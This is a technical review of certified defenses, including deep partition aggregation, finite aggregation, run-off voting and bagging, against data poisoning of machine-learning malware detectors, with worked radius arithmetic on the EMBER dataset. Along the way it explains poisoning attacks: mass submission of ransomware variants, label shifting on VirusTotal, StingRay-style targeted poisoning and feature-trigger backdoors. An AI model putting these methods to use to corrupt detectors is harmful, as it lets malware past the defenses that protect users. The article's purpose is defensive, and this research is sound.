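# Certified and partition-aggregation defenses against poisoning of malware detectors

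## How malware detectors can be poisoned, and what a certificate promises

A malware detector is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign. Antivirus products have long done this with signatures, which are hashes or byte patterns that analysts extract from malware they have already caught. Many products now also use a machine-learning model, which learns what malware tends to look like from a large collection of labelled files, so it can flag files that nobody has written a signature for.

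Malware detectors are vulnerable because people who write malware can contribute to the collection of samples used for training. *Data poisoning* means inserting, deleting, altering or mislabelling training samples to change what the trained model predicts. Researchers have proposed filters, which try to find and remove poisoned samples, and *certified defenses*, which can leave them in place. A certified defense comes with a proof that the verdict on a particular file would have been the same whatever the attacker did, provided the attacker poisoned no more than a stated number of samples.

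### From a submitted file to a retrained model

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe the usual pipeline for training a malware detector. Ordinary users upload programs to a threat-intelligence platform such as VirusTotal. The platform runs each file through a pool of antivirus engines (over 70, according to Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*) and stores the file with their verdicts. A security company buys access to these files and verdicts. It turns each file's verdicts into a single label, typically by calling the file malicious once the number of detections passes a threshold, and adds a smaller set of files that its own staff have vetted. Software then converts each file into a row of numbers, the *feature vector*, and a training algorithm fits a model to the rows and their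 labels.

The company has to repeat this process because detectors become outdated. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai (2020) point out that the need to keep collecting files from many sources gives attackers a target. Checking every file by hand is infeasible. Severi and colleagues put the number of labelled files needed for good detection at tens to hundreds of millions, partly because harmless software is so varied. It includes custom programs, many versions of the same product, and output from different compilers.

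An outsider can influence this pipeline at its first step by choosing which files to upload and how many. The labels look safer because the attacker does not run the antivirus engines. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites malware detection as a case where an external process assigns the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same example to illustrate *clean-label* poisoning, in which the adversary controls the training examples but not their labels.

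Two research groups have partly refuted the assumption that labels are beyond an attacker's reach. Lan and colleagues got antivirus engines to flag harmless Android apps as malicious without making the apps do any harm. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shifted labels in both directions with small changes to executable files that barely affected the features a machine-learning detector uses. Their evidence is stronger for making benign files look malicious. On VirusTotal, they pushed benign files past the detection counts that dataset builders commonly treat as malicious. They also substantially lowered the counts for malware, which they describe as a potential risk.

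### EMBER and the models trained on it

Most companies keep their training data private, so academic work relies on public datasets. The most important one here is EMBER, which Anderson and Roth (2018) built from 1.1 million Windows executables. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files. Researchers who test certified defenses use the 600,000 labelled ones. The test set has another 200,000 files, half of them malicious. These come from the last two months of 2017, after the training files, to test how well a model handles newer software.

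EMBER contains features that Anderson and Roth extracted from programs without running them, but not the programs themselves. The features cover each file's size, header fields, section properties, imported and exported functions, byte statistics, and counts of printable strings. Their code turns these into a vector of 2,351 numbers. It hashes the names of imported libraries and functions into 1,280 of those positions, because the number of possible names is unlimited. Some later papers give 2,381 features because, as *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) explains, the second version of the format added a group describing the file's data directories.

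EMBER's labels came from VirusTotal. A file counts as benign if no vendor flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did, which leaves out the files vendors disagreed about. Anderson and Roth call the result "a relatively 'easy' dataset", and accuracy on EMBER may not carry over to a real stream of files, which includes the disputed ones. A successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), extends the collection beyond Windows executables, but the older editions remain in use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on the 2018 data.

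Two kinds of model appear often in the literature. Anderson and Roth released a set of *gradient-boosted decision trees*, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Their model has 100 trees with 31 leaves each and uses the LightGBM software library. Severi and colleagues added EmberNN, a neural network with four fully connected layers.

Either model gives a file a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the operator's cutoff. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign files that the detector flags. At a cutoff of 0.871, the original EMBER model flags fewer than 0.1% of the 100,000 benign files in the test set and catches about 93% of the malware. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches over 98%. Accuracy, including certified accuracy, is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

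### Kinds of poisoning

NIST classifies attacks by what they damage. *Availability* attacks degrade the model's overall performance, so they tend to show up in ordinary accuracy measurements. Malware researchers worry more about attacks that preserve overall performance but change the verdict on files the attacker cares about.

*Label flipping* changes only the label of a training sample, such as changing the label on a piece of ransomware from "malicious" to "benign". Few outsiders can edit a company's database, but Yang and colleagues achieve much the same effect by submitting a slightly modified copy of the malware as a new sample that already carries the wrong label. For a certificate, this is an insertion rather than a label flip, and the distinction will matter when samples are counted.

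*Sample insertion* needs no wrong labels. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) records a real incident in which McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many variants of a single file within a short time. The variants' code was between 74 and 98 percent similar, and they all had the same compile time. Some would not run but still counted as members of the family. NIST lists the incident as a real-world poisoning attack and describes its aim as getting that ransomware misclassified.

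A *trigger-less* targeted attack changes the detector's verdict on a chosen file without altering the file. Suciu and colleagues presented one such attack, StingRay, in *Technical Report* (2018). In its Android example, the attacker adds benign-looking apps to the training data that share some features with the attacker's malicious app, until the detector lets the malicious app through. These attacks can also harm an innocent developer. Lan and colleagues made detectors flag a particular unaltered benign app by poisoning 0.015% of the training data, and in some configurations five poisoned apps were enough.

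In a *backdoor* attack, the poison teaches the model to react to a *trigger*, a pattern that the attacker later puts into the file to be tested. Severi and colleagues poisoned the training set with benign Windows programs that had an unusual combination of feature values, so that malware with the same combination passed as benign. In their strongest version, with a trigger of 8 of the 2,351 features and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), the LightGBM model recognised less than 3% of the triggered malware that it had previously caught. Its accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

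### Filters, and what a test can establish

The natural response is to clean the data first. One early method, Reject on Negative Impact, drops a training sample if adding it makes the model noticeably worse. Another, Micromodels, trains separate classifiers on successive slices of time and lets them vote on which samples look suspicious, in the hope that an attack is too brief to touch more than a few slices. (Certified defenses also split the data and take a vote, but they vote on the file under test and need no such hope.)

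These filters assume, as *Technical Report* explains, that poisoned samples stand out from the rest and visibly hurt the model. An attacker who knows this can choose samples that do neither. NIST reaches a similar judgement about sanitization in general. It works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the poison is sparse and discreet, and two well-known techniques from image recognition failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. In the most recent test, Yang and colleagues tried six defenses against their attack, which on average fooled detectors on about 92% of the selected files when no defense was used. Under the strongest of the six, the figure was still 82%.

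A filter may well still stop a clumsy attack. But a successful test is evidence only about the attacks tested, and an attacker can read the paper and try a different one.

### What a certificate says, exactly

Write *D* for a training set and *f*(*D*, *x*) for the label that a model trained on *D* gives to file *x*. Here *D* is a set of pairs, each made of a file and its label. Let *D* ⊖ *D′* be the symmetric difference of two training sets, meaning everything that is in one of them but not in both. A certificate of radius *r* for the file *x* is a proof of this statement:

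*f*(*D′*, *x*) = *f*(*D*, *x*) for every training set *D′* with |*D* ⊖ *D′*| ≤ *r*.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes the size of the symmetric difference as the minimum number of samples one has to insert or remove to turn one set into the other. This number does not depend on the attack method, so the guarantee covers StingRay, mass submission, flipped labels and any method that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the total change stays within *r*. A tested filter, by contrast, has been shown to work only against the attacks used in its tests.

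The *certified radius* of a file is the largest *r* for which the defense can prove the statement. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it as a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. The true number may be higher, because a defense can fail to prove something that is nevertheless true. The definition also requires that training on the same data always gives the same model, which developers can arrange by fixing the random seeds. (Certificates based on random subsamples work differently and hold with high probability.)

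A toy training set of five files, *a* to *e*, shows how the counting works.

| The attacker's change | New training set | Found in only one of the two sets | Units of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a sixth file *f* | *a, b, c, d, e, f* | *f* | 1 |
| Deletes *c* | *a, b, d, e* | *c* | 1 |
| Alters *c* into *c′* | *a, b, c′, d, e* | *c* and *c′* | 2 |
| Flips the label of *c* | *a, b, c* (new label), *d, e* | *c* with its old label, *c* with its new one | 2 |

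Altering a file counts as two units because the comparison records only which elements differ, so an alteration looks the same as a deletion plus an insertion. A certificate of radius 1 therefore covers any single inserted file but no altered one, and a certificate of radius 5 covers two alterations and one insertion. Each file that someone uploads to a public platform is an insertion and counts as one unit. Levine and Feizi also offer a separate certificate for attackers who can only flip labels, in which each flip counts as one unit.

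The definition starts from *D*, but a certificate is still useful to a company that does not know whether *D* is clean. Distance between sets is symmetric, and Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, prove for their own defense that if the defense computes radius *r* from a possibly poisoned set, and the unknown clean set lies within *r* of it, then training on the clean set would have produced the same verdict.

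Researchers summarise results on a test set with *certified accuracy*, the share of test files that the system classifies correctly and whose radius is at least a given budget. If a detector classifies 950 of 1,000 files correctly, and 700 of those have a radius of at least 10, its certified accuracy at budget 10 is 70%. Zhang and colleagues instead state budgets as a percentage of *altered* samples, so a budget of 0.1% of EMBER's 600,000 training files means 600 altered files, for which they require a radius of 1,200.

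### Limits that come with the definition

A certificate covers the prediction for one file. Every other file needs its own certificate, which may have a radius of zero. Other researchers have proved guarantees about average accuracy, but Levine and Feizi note that these assume training and test data come from the same distribution and don't apply to any specific file. The proof behind a single certificate doesn't need that assumption. But certified accuracy depends on which files are in the test set, so it could be lower on next year's malware.

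A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction will stay unchanged, not that it is correct. If a detector trained on clean data would classify a new kind of spyware as benign by a wide margin, that wrong prediction will get a large certified radius. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but only because the test set is labeled. In deployment the correct label is unknown, and the radius alone does not reveal it.

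Finally, the certificate holds only within its threat model. If the attacker poisons even one sample more than the radius allows, the certificate is void, although the verdict may not change. It also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the training code. The literature disagrees about backdoor triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoors among the attacks that voting defenses cover, assuming that the trigger would fail against a model trained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues reject this assumption and build a defense that also bounds changes to the tested file. For malware their caution seems right, since attackers can often fool a cleanly trained detector just by modifying the file, and Severi and colleagues cite demonstrations of this against commercial products.

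Many certified defenses train *k* models, the *base classifiers*, each on a small part of the data, so that a poisoned sample can affect only a limited number of them. The ensemble then counts their votes and flags a file if the number of "malicious" votes reaches the *vote threshold*, *t*. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but it also means that fewer changed votes can overturn a malicious verdict. If a file's radius is smaller than the budget, the system *abstains*, giving no certified verdict, and the operator still has to decide whether to let the file run.

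## Splitting the training set and taking a vote: deep partition aggregation

Deep partition aggregation, or DPA, is the simplest of the voting defenses, and many of the others build on it. Levine and Feizi wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first method to certify individual predictions against inserted and deleted training samples. A fixed rule sorts the training samples into *k* separate partitions, one for each base classifier.

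### The procedure

The sorting rule is a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sample into a whole number. Dividing that number by *k* leaves a remainder between 0 and *k* − 1, and the remainder is the sample's partition number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. A malware company could use a cryptographic hash of each file.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. Suppose a company instead assigned files to partitions in order of arrival, the first to partition 0, the second to partition 1, and so on. One extra file at the start would push every later file into the next partition, and all *k* models would change. With a hash, the extra file lands in one partition and the other files stay where they were.

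Training must also be deterministic, as the definition of a certificate requires. Neural-network training normally depends on the order of the samples and on random numbers, so Levine and Feizi sort each partition before training and use the partition's number as the random seed. When they used one seed for all partitions instead, the ensemble became slightly less accurate in most experiments, apparently because the models made more of the same mistakes. A large ensemble would almost always be right if its models erred independently and each was right more than half the time, but voting would gain nothing if they all erred on the same files.

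At test time, each model classifies the file, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the class with the lower number, so a tied file counts as benign if benign is class 0 and malicious is class 1.

### Why the radius is half the gap

For a file *x*, let *N*₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and *N*₂ the number for the runner-up. Let *τ* be 1 if the runner-up would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is

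*r* = ⌊(*N*₁ − *N*₂ − *τ*) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. To prove this, take any training set *D′* that differs from *D* by at most *r* insertions and deletions.

1. Each inserted or deleted sample has one hash value, so it changes the contents of one partition. At most *r* partitions differ between *D* and *D′*.
2. A partition with the same contents produces the same model, which casts the same vote on *x*. At most *r* votes differ.
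3. A changed vote takes at most one vote from the winner and gives at most one to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap by at most 2. The new gap is at least *N*₁ − *N*₂ − 2*r*.
4. The formula for *r* guarantees that 2*r* ≤ *N*₁ − *N*₂ − *τ*. The new gap is therefore at least *τ*, which is just enough for the original class to win.

With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each rival class, and the closest one determines the radius. The proof does not depend on the features, the model or the poison, so the base classifiers can be neural networks, boosted trees or any other models trained deterministically.

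The proof makes two worst-case assumptions, that every poisoned sample lands in a different partition and that a single sample is enough to change a model's vote. The first makes the guarantee only slightly more pessimistic. If 600 files fall at random into 3,000 partitions, they reach about 544 different ones, and an attacker who knows the hash function could choose files that each land in a different partition. The second overstates the attacker's power much more, since one poisoned file among 200 will often leave the vote unchanged.

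### The arithmetic on EMBER

With *k* = 3,000 partitions, each model trains on an average of *s* = 200 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files. There are only two classes, so *N*₂ = 3,000 − *N*₁, and the formula reduces to a radius of *N*₁ − 1,500 for a benign prediction and *N*₁ − 1,501 for a malicious one.

Suppose an attacker inserts 600 files, 0.1% of the training set. The attacker can change at most 600 votes, so a file that started with 2,100 benign votes is still classified as benign. In the worst case the vote is tied at 1,500 to 1,500, and the tie rule favors benign.

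An altered file can spoil two partitions instead of one, because it may hash to a new partition and so affect both the one it left and the one it joined. Altering 600 files can therefore change 1,200 votes, and the verdict needs 2,700 votes to survive that.

| Attack on 600,000 files | Radius needed | Votes needed, benign verdict | Votes needed, malicious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 inserted (0.01%) | 60 | 1,560 | 1,561 |
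| 600 inserted (0.1%) | 600 | 2,100 | 2,101 |
| 600 altered (0.1%) | 1,200 | 2,700 | 2,701 |
| 1,500 inserted (0.25%) | 1,500 | 3,000 | cannot be certified |

The last row is the ceiling. Even a unanimous vote has a gap of only *k*, so the radius is never more than *k*/2. If the training set has *n* samples, then *k* = *n*/*s*, and the largest insertion rate that DPA can certify is

*r*/*n* ≤ 1/(2*s*).

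At *s* = 200 this is 0.25%, or 0.125% for alterations. More generally, if a share *p* of the models votes for the winning class, the certified insertion rate is about (2*p* − 1)/(2*s*). To certify a rate of 1%, the partitions can hold no more than 50 files each on average if every model agrees, and no more than 40 if nine in ten agree. (All of these figures are for a simple majority. A different vote threshold moves them.)

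As a share of the training set, the ceiling does not depend on how large the training set is. A company with a hundred times as much data can train a hundred times as many models, and an attacker then needs a hundred times as many files.

### How small the partitions can be

The only way to raise the ceiling is to make the partitions smaller, which makes the models trained on them worse. Levine and Feizi's original DPA experiments, now mostly of historical interest, show both effects on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). In the table, the median radius is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

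| Dataset | *k* | *s* | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Ceiling *k*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |
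| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

Using more partitions raised the median radius on the digits, to about 0.85% of the training set, but lowered it on the CIFAR-10 photographs, because the models became too weak for the extra votes to help. The best median radius on CIFAR-10 was nine images, or 0.018% of the training set.

These numbers are a poor guide to malware detection, partly because it has only two classes. The 3,000 digit models were right less than half the time on average, but their vote was right 93% of the time. That can happen with ten classes because the wrong votes are split among nine wrong classes, whereas in malware detection they all go to the same one.

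A later study, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, offers a rule of thumb for choosing *k*: divide the size of the dataset by the task's *sample complexity*, which is roughly the number of samples a learner needs to do the task well. The result estimates how many base models one can train without losing accuracy. EMBER has 600,000 training files, so it would support 3,000 partitions if some learner could detect malware well from 200 files. If the learner needed 6,000 files, EMBER would support only 100 partitions, and the ceiling would fall to 50 inserted files.

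The 1/(2*s*) ceiling alone implies that the most valuable improvement would be a learner that needs less data. The same study also cites a conjecture which implies that DPA is close to the best possible defense when it uses the most data-efficient learner available.

Training many models need not take long, since each one sees little data. In Levine and Feizi's digit experiments with *k* = 1,200, each model took about 20 seconds on one graphics processor, or 6.6 hours for the whole ensemble, and the models can train in parallel. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* reduces the computation further by shrinking the models. The computation in most neural networks grows with the square of layer width, so dividing the width by √*k* keeps the total for *k* models roughly constant. On 1.28 million ImageNet images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, one full-sized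 network trained in 5.3 hours and an ensemble of 16 narrower ones in 2.9.

Prediction took longer with the ensemble. The single network classified 50,000 images in 14.8 seconds, while the 16-model ensemble took 119.4. Larger batches narrowed the difference to 13.6 against 77.9 seconds. An antivirus product scans far more files than it trains on, so prediction time probably matters more than training time. Also, 16 models can certify at most eight insertions, which is 0.0006% of that training set. An ensemble with a useful radius would need hundreds or thousands of models, and the study did not time ensembles that large.

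### Pipeline steps that void the proof

The second step of the proof requires each model to depend only on its own partition. Ordinary machine-learning code often violates this without anyone noticing. Levine and Feizi found an example in a network design they had borrowed. Its code rescaled the images with constants computed from the entire training set, even when the network trained on a small subset. They call the error minor and recompute the constants for each partition.

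One inserted image shifts the constants slightly, which changes the input to all *k* models. This may well have little effect on accuracy, but the certificate's proof then covers no insertions. The same problem can arise at several points in a malware pipeline.

| Step | How one inserted file reaches every model | A version that keeps the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scaling | The file shifts the mean or range of a feature over the whole training set | Compute the constants within each partition |
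| Feature selection | The file changes which features look informative | Fix the features in advance, or select them within each partition |
| Tuning | The file tips the choice between two settings, such as the number of trees | Tune on files that outsiders could not influence |
| Pretraining | All the models start from one network that has already learned from the file | Pretrain only on trusted files |

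EMBER's features pass this test because the code computes each file's features from that file alone, and hashing the imported names avoids a vocabulary built from the whole collection. Removing near-duplicate files fails it, because whether a file stays depends on which others are present.

The certificate must also count changed labels. If one upload led antivirus vendors to change their verdicts on fifty files already in the training set, that upload would count as fifty altered samples.

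Processing each file separately keeps the certificate valid and can improve accuracy. Levine and Feizi corrected the contrast of each traffic-sign image separately. With 50 partitions, the average accuracy of one model rose from 73.9% to 81.0%, and the median radius rose from 20 to 23. By the same logic, a company could add files vetted by its own staff to the training sets of all *k* models. The certificate would then cover only changes to the remaining files.

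### When the attacker can change only labels

Levine and Feizi's second method, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), assumes an attacker who can flip labels but cannot add, remove or edit files. Each model can therefore learn from all the files, but it can use only the labels in its own partition.

The method sorts the files by their contents, ignoring the labels, and assigns them to the partitions in turn. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot change this order, so each flip affects only one model and this certificate counts it as a single unit. The method would be unsafe if the attacker could insert files, because that could change the order. To avoid training *k* models on the full collection, Levine and Feizi first train one network on the unlabelled images to extract features, and then fit *k* small classifiers on those features.

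The results are far better than with plain DPA. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the median radius was 392 flips at 89% accuracy, whereas plain DPA had no median radius. In an even more extreme test, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi gave each partition a single label. An algorithm sorted the 13,007 images into two clusters without using labels, and each labelled image then voted on which cluster was which digit. The accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

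That example relies almost entirely on the unlabelled images, but in malware detection the unlabelled files come from the same outsiders as the poison. SS-DPA offers no guarantee against the mislabelled copies that Yang and colleagues submit, since those are insertions. The method would suit a company that has a fixed archive of trusted files and buys only the labels from elsewhere.

### Exact certificates against label flips

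Even for label flips, the DPA formula gives only a lower bound, because it assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption by calculating how many labels in each model's partition an attacker would have to flip to change that model's vote. It then finds the set of votes that would change the outcome with the fewest flips.

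With two classes, the attacker does best by first turning the votes that take the fewest flips. If 8 of 10 models call a file malicious and ties count as benign, the attacker has to turn three votes. The DPA formula gives a radius of ⌊(8 − 2 − 1)/2⌋ = 2. But if the three easiest votes to turn take 4, 6 and 9 flips, the attack needs 19, and the true radius is 18. With more than two classes, a vote can change to any of several classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that the problem is then a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing items under a limit, and that an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to the number of classes times *k*².

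The harder part is finding the cost of a single vote. For this they use a known result that a neural network with extremely wide layers behaves like a *kernel method*, which predicts by comparing the test file with each training file. If the training penalises complexity strongly enough, one such method takes a very simple form. Write *y*ᵢ for the label of training file *i*, either +1 or −1, and *Q*ᵢ for its similarity to the test file. The prediction is then the sign of

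*y*₁*Q*₁ + *y*₂*Q*₂ + … + *y*ₘ*Q*ₘ,

where *m* is the number of files in the partition. The attacker does best by flipping the label with the largest contribution to the current verdict, then the next largest, until the sign changes. If five files contribute +3, +3, +2, +2 and −1, the sum is 9. The first flip brings it down to 3 and the second to −3, so this vote costs two flips. For two classes the count is exact. For more, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds for each model, and the resulting bounds for the ensemble mostly coincide.

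Their results suggest that so many partitions may be unnecessary. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 10 partitions gave a median radius of 219 flips and 1,000 partitions gave 173. On the handwritten digits, 12 partitions gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82. A single CIFAR-10 model with no partitions still had certified predictions at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi could certify nothing beyond 500 flips, which is *k*/2 for their largest ensemble. The *k*/2 ceiling is therefore a limit of DPA's proof, and a proof that uses the models' internal workings can exceed it.

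The comparisons of 10 with 1,000 partitions and of 12 with 1,200 use strongly regularised models, which are trained to avoid fitting individual samples closely. With weak regularisation, more partitions helped instead. Levine and Feizi's 1,000-partition ensemble, built from different models, also had a higher median radius on CIFAR-10 (392) than either figure in the new experiment. Their measure was also stricter, because they took the median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues included only correctly classified ones.

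The certificates for single models are exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the error shrinks as the width grows. The experiments use images, and the method covers only label flips. A similar calculation for inserted files would be much more useful to a malware company, because an inserted file can have any features the attacker likes. The simple sum above doesn't describe everything such a file can change.

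### Overlapping partitions

Finite aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, keeps the insertion-and-deletion threat model and uses the votes to certify a larger radius. It splits the training set into *kd* small partitions instead of *k* and copies each partition to *d* of *kd* models. Each model still learns from 1/*k* of the data, and a poisoned sample reaches *d* models, the same share of the ensemble as before.

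The gain comes from knowing which models share a training sample. Some of those models may already vote for the class the attacker wants, so poisoning them adds no votes for that class.

Suppose plain DPA uses *k* = 6 models, and 4 classify a file as malicious and 2 as benign. One inserted sample can change one vote, which makes the count 3 to 3. The tie goes to benign, so the radius is 0.

Now let *d* = 3, which gives 18 models, and suppose the votes split in the same proportion, 12 malicious to 6 benign. Suppose also that the models form a ring in which two malicious votes always alternate with one benign vote, and that each small partition feeds three neighbouring models. A poisoned sample then always reaches two models that vote malicious and one that already votes benign. It can turn only two votes to benign, which makes the count 10 to 8 and leaves the file classified as malicious,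 so the radius is 1.

The certificate adds up the damage from the *r* most harmful partitions and checks whether the total could close the gap. With the same models, the result is never worse than the DPA formula, but the gain is limited when there are only two classes. If a share *p* of all the models votes for the winner, then on average the same share of the models affected by a small partition votes for the winner, and the most harmful partitions do at least the average damage. The radius therefore cannot exceed *k*(1 − 1/(2*p*)), compared with *k*(*p* − ½) for DPA, an improvement by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

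In the EMBER example, the radius for a file with 70% of the votes could rise from 600 to at most 857, and for one with 90%, from 1,200 to at most 1,333. The radius for a file with a unanimous vote would not increase, so the 1/(2*s*) ceiling stays the same.

On images, the largest gains in certified accuracy were 3.05 percentage points on the digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, with little change in ordinary accuracy. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32 on CIFAR-10, the new calculation gave 38% of the test images a larger radius, by 1.18 samples on average. The price is *d* times as many models to train and run. For EMBER with *k* = 3,000 and *d* = 16, that would be 48,000. (As *d* grows without limit, the scheme turns into training on random subsamples, which is where the probabilistic certificates come from.)

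*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* also tests how pessimistic it is to certify each test input separately. Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poison for every test input. When the attacker had to use the same single insertion or deletion against the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the guaranteed accuracy of DPA with 50 partitions rose only from 67.85% to 68.79%. The difference may be bigger for larger budgets, but the calculation is too slow to check them. However, the file-by-file figure is the right one for a malware author who wants to get one particular program past the detector, which is the usual goal.

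### Run-off election, and why it adds nothing with two classes

A plain vote counts only each model's highest-scoring class and ignores its scores for the others. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores by adding a second round. Each model first votes for its highest-scoring class, and then votes again between the two classes with the most votes, choosing the one it scores higher. If those two are "cat" and "dog", a model that first voted for "deer" now votes for one of them. In the paper's seven-model example, one poisoned sample can change the result of the plain vote, while changing the run-off result takes at least two.

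An attacker can defeat the predicted class in either round, so the certificate takes the smaller of two numbers:

- For the first round, it is the number of samples needed to push two other classes ahead of the predicted class at once.
- For the second round, it is the number needed to get some rival *c* into the run-off and have it win there. The attacker needs both, so this is the larger of the two costs, and the certificate uses the rival for which it is smallest.

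Now suppose that the only classes are benign and malicious. Both classes automatically reach the second round, because eliminating the predicted class in the first round would take two other classes. The attacker can therefore change the prediction only by making the rival class win the second round. But each model's higher-scoring class is the one it voted for in the first round, so the votes in the two rounds are identical.

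According to Rezaei and colleagues, changing the prediction takes an attack of size at least ⌈*g*/2⌉ (*g*/2 rounded up), where *g* is the gap *N*₁ − *N*₂, plus 1 if the predicted class wins ties. The certified radius is therefore ⌈*g*/2⌉ − 1. This equals ⌊(*N*₁ − *N*₂ − 1)/2⌋ if the predicted class loses ties and ⌊(*N*₁ − *N*₂)/2⌋ if it wins them, which is the DPA radius in both cases. A run-off therefore adds nothing to a detector that only separates malicious files from benign ones, though it could still help a system that sorts malware into families.

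The same paper contains a second idea that does not depend on the number of classes. The method trains *d* models with different random seeds on each partition and averages their scores to determine the partition's single vote. This improves the quality of each vote and leaves the proof unchanged, because a poisoned sample still reaches only one partition.

Together with the run-off, this gave the largest gains of any method here. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, *d* = 32 and a budget of 20 samples, certified accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation with the same number of models. The run-off added at most 3.7 points on that dataset, so better base models seem to account for most of the difference. The size of the jump is somewhat suspicious, however, because accuracy was only 27.5% with *d* = 16, and on the traffic signs going from 16 to 32 models per partition made almost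 no difference (58.0% and 58.4% at the same budget).

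## Random subsamples: bagging and its probabilistic certificate

Like disjoint partitioning, *bagging* (short for bootstrap aggregating) can keep a poisoned file away from most of the models. It trains each base classifier on its own random sample of the training set, so a given file may reach several models or none. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 1996 to make predictions more stable, not to defend against attacks.

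Security researchers took up bagging about fifteen years later. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether bagging makes linear spam filters more robust by spreading their weight more evenly over the input features. The next year, in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) proposed bagging as a defense against poisoning in spam filtering and network intrusion detection. They argued that poisoned samples are a kind of outlier. Bagging was already known to reduce the influence of outliers, especially if the most outlying samples are less likely to be drawn.

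That proposal came without a proof. Drawing suspicious samples less often can also fail, as any filter can, when an attacker makes the poison look ordinary. A decade later, in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) gave a proof for a version that draws every sample with the same probability, without trying to guess which ones are poisoned.

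### How far poisoned files can move the vote

Bagging draws *s* files at random, with replacement, from a training set of *n* files, trains a model on them, and uses it to classify the file under test. Such a model picks the leading label with probability *p*₁ and the runner-up with probability *p*₂. The theorem applies to an ideal ensemble with one vote for each of the *n*ˢ possible subsamples, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two labels' shares of the vote. Nobody can train that many models, but a company can estimate the shares from a smaller number.

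Now suppose the attacker alters *r* of the files. A subsample misses all of them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)ˢ, and models trained on those subsamples vote as they did before. The remaining share, 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)ˢ, contains at least one altered file. In the worst case all of these models used to vote for the leading label and now vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice their share. The verdict therefore stands if

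*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 2(1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)ˢ).

Jia and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, but for altered files it reduces to the count above. Solving the inequality for *r* gives, up to tiny rounding terms, their formula for attacks that only alter files.

For EMBER, let *n* = 600,000, *s* = 200 and *r* = 600. Then 0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.819, so the attacker can affect about 18.1% of the subsamples, and the gap in vote share must exceed about 0.363. The two classes' shares add up to 1, so the leading label needs more than about 68.1% of the vote.

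Inserted files do less damage. They create new subsamples but leave all the old ones available, so they dilute both labels' votes instead of taking votes only from the leader. The condition becomes

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (1 + *r*/*n*)ˢ − 1.

For 600 inserted files the gap must exceed 0.221, which takes 61.1% of the vote.

| Attack on 600,000 files, *s* = 200 | Disjoint partitions | Bagging, ideal ensemble |
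|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote needed against 600 inserted files | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Share of the vote needed against 600 altered files | 90.0% | 68.1% |
| Most inserted files that a unanimous vote can withstand | 1,500 | 2,083 |
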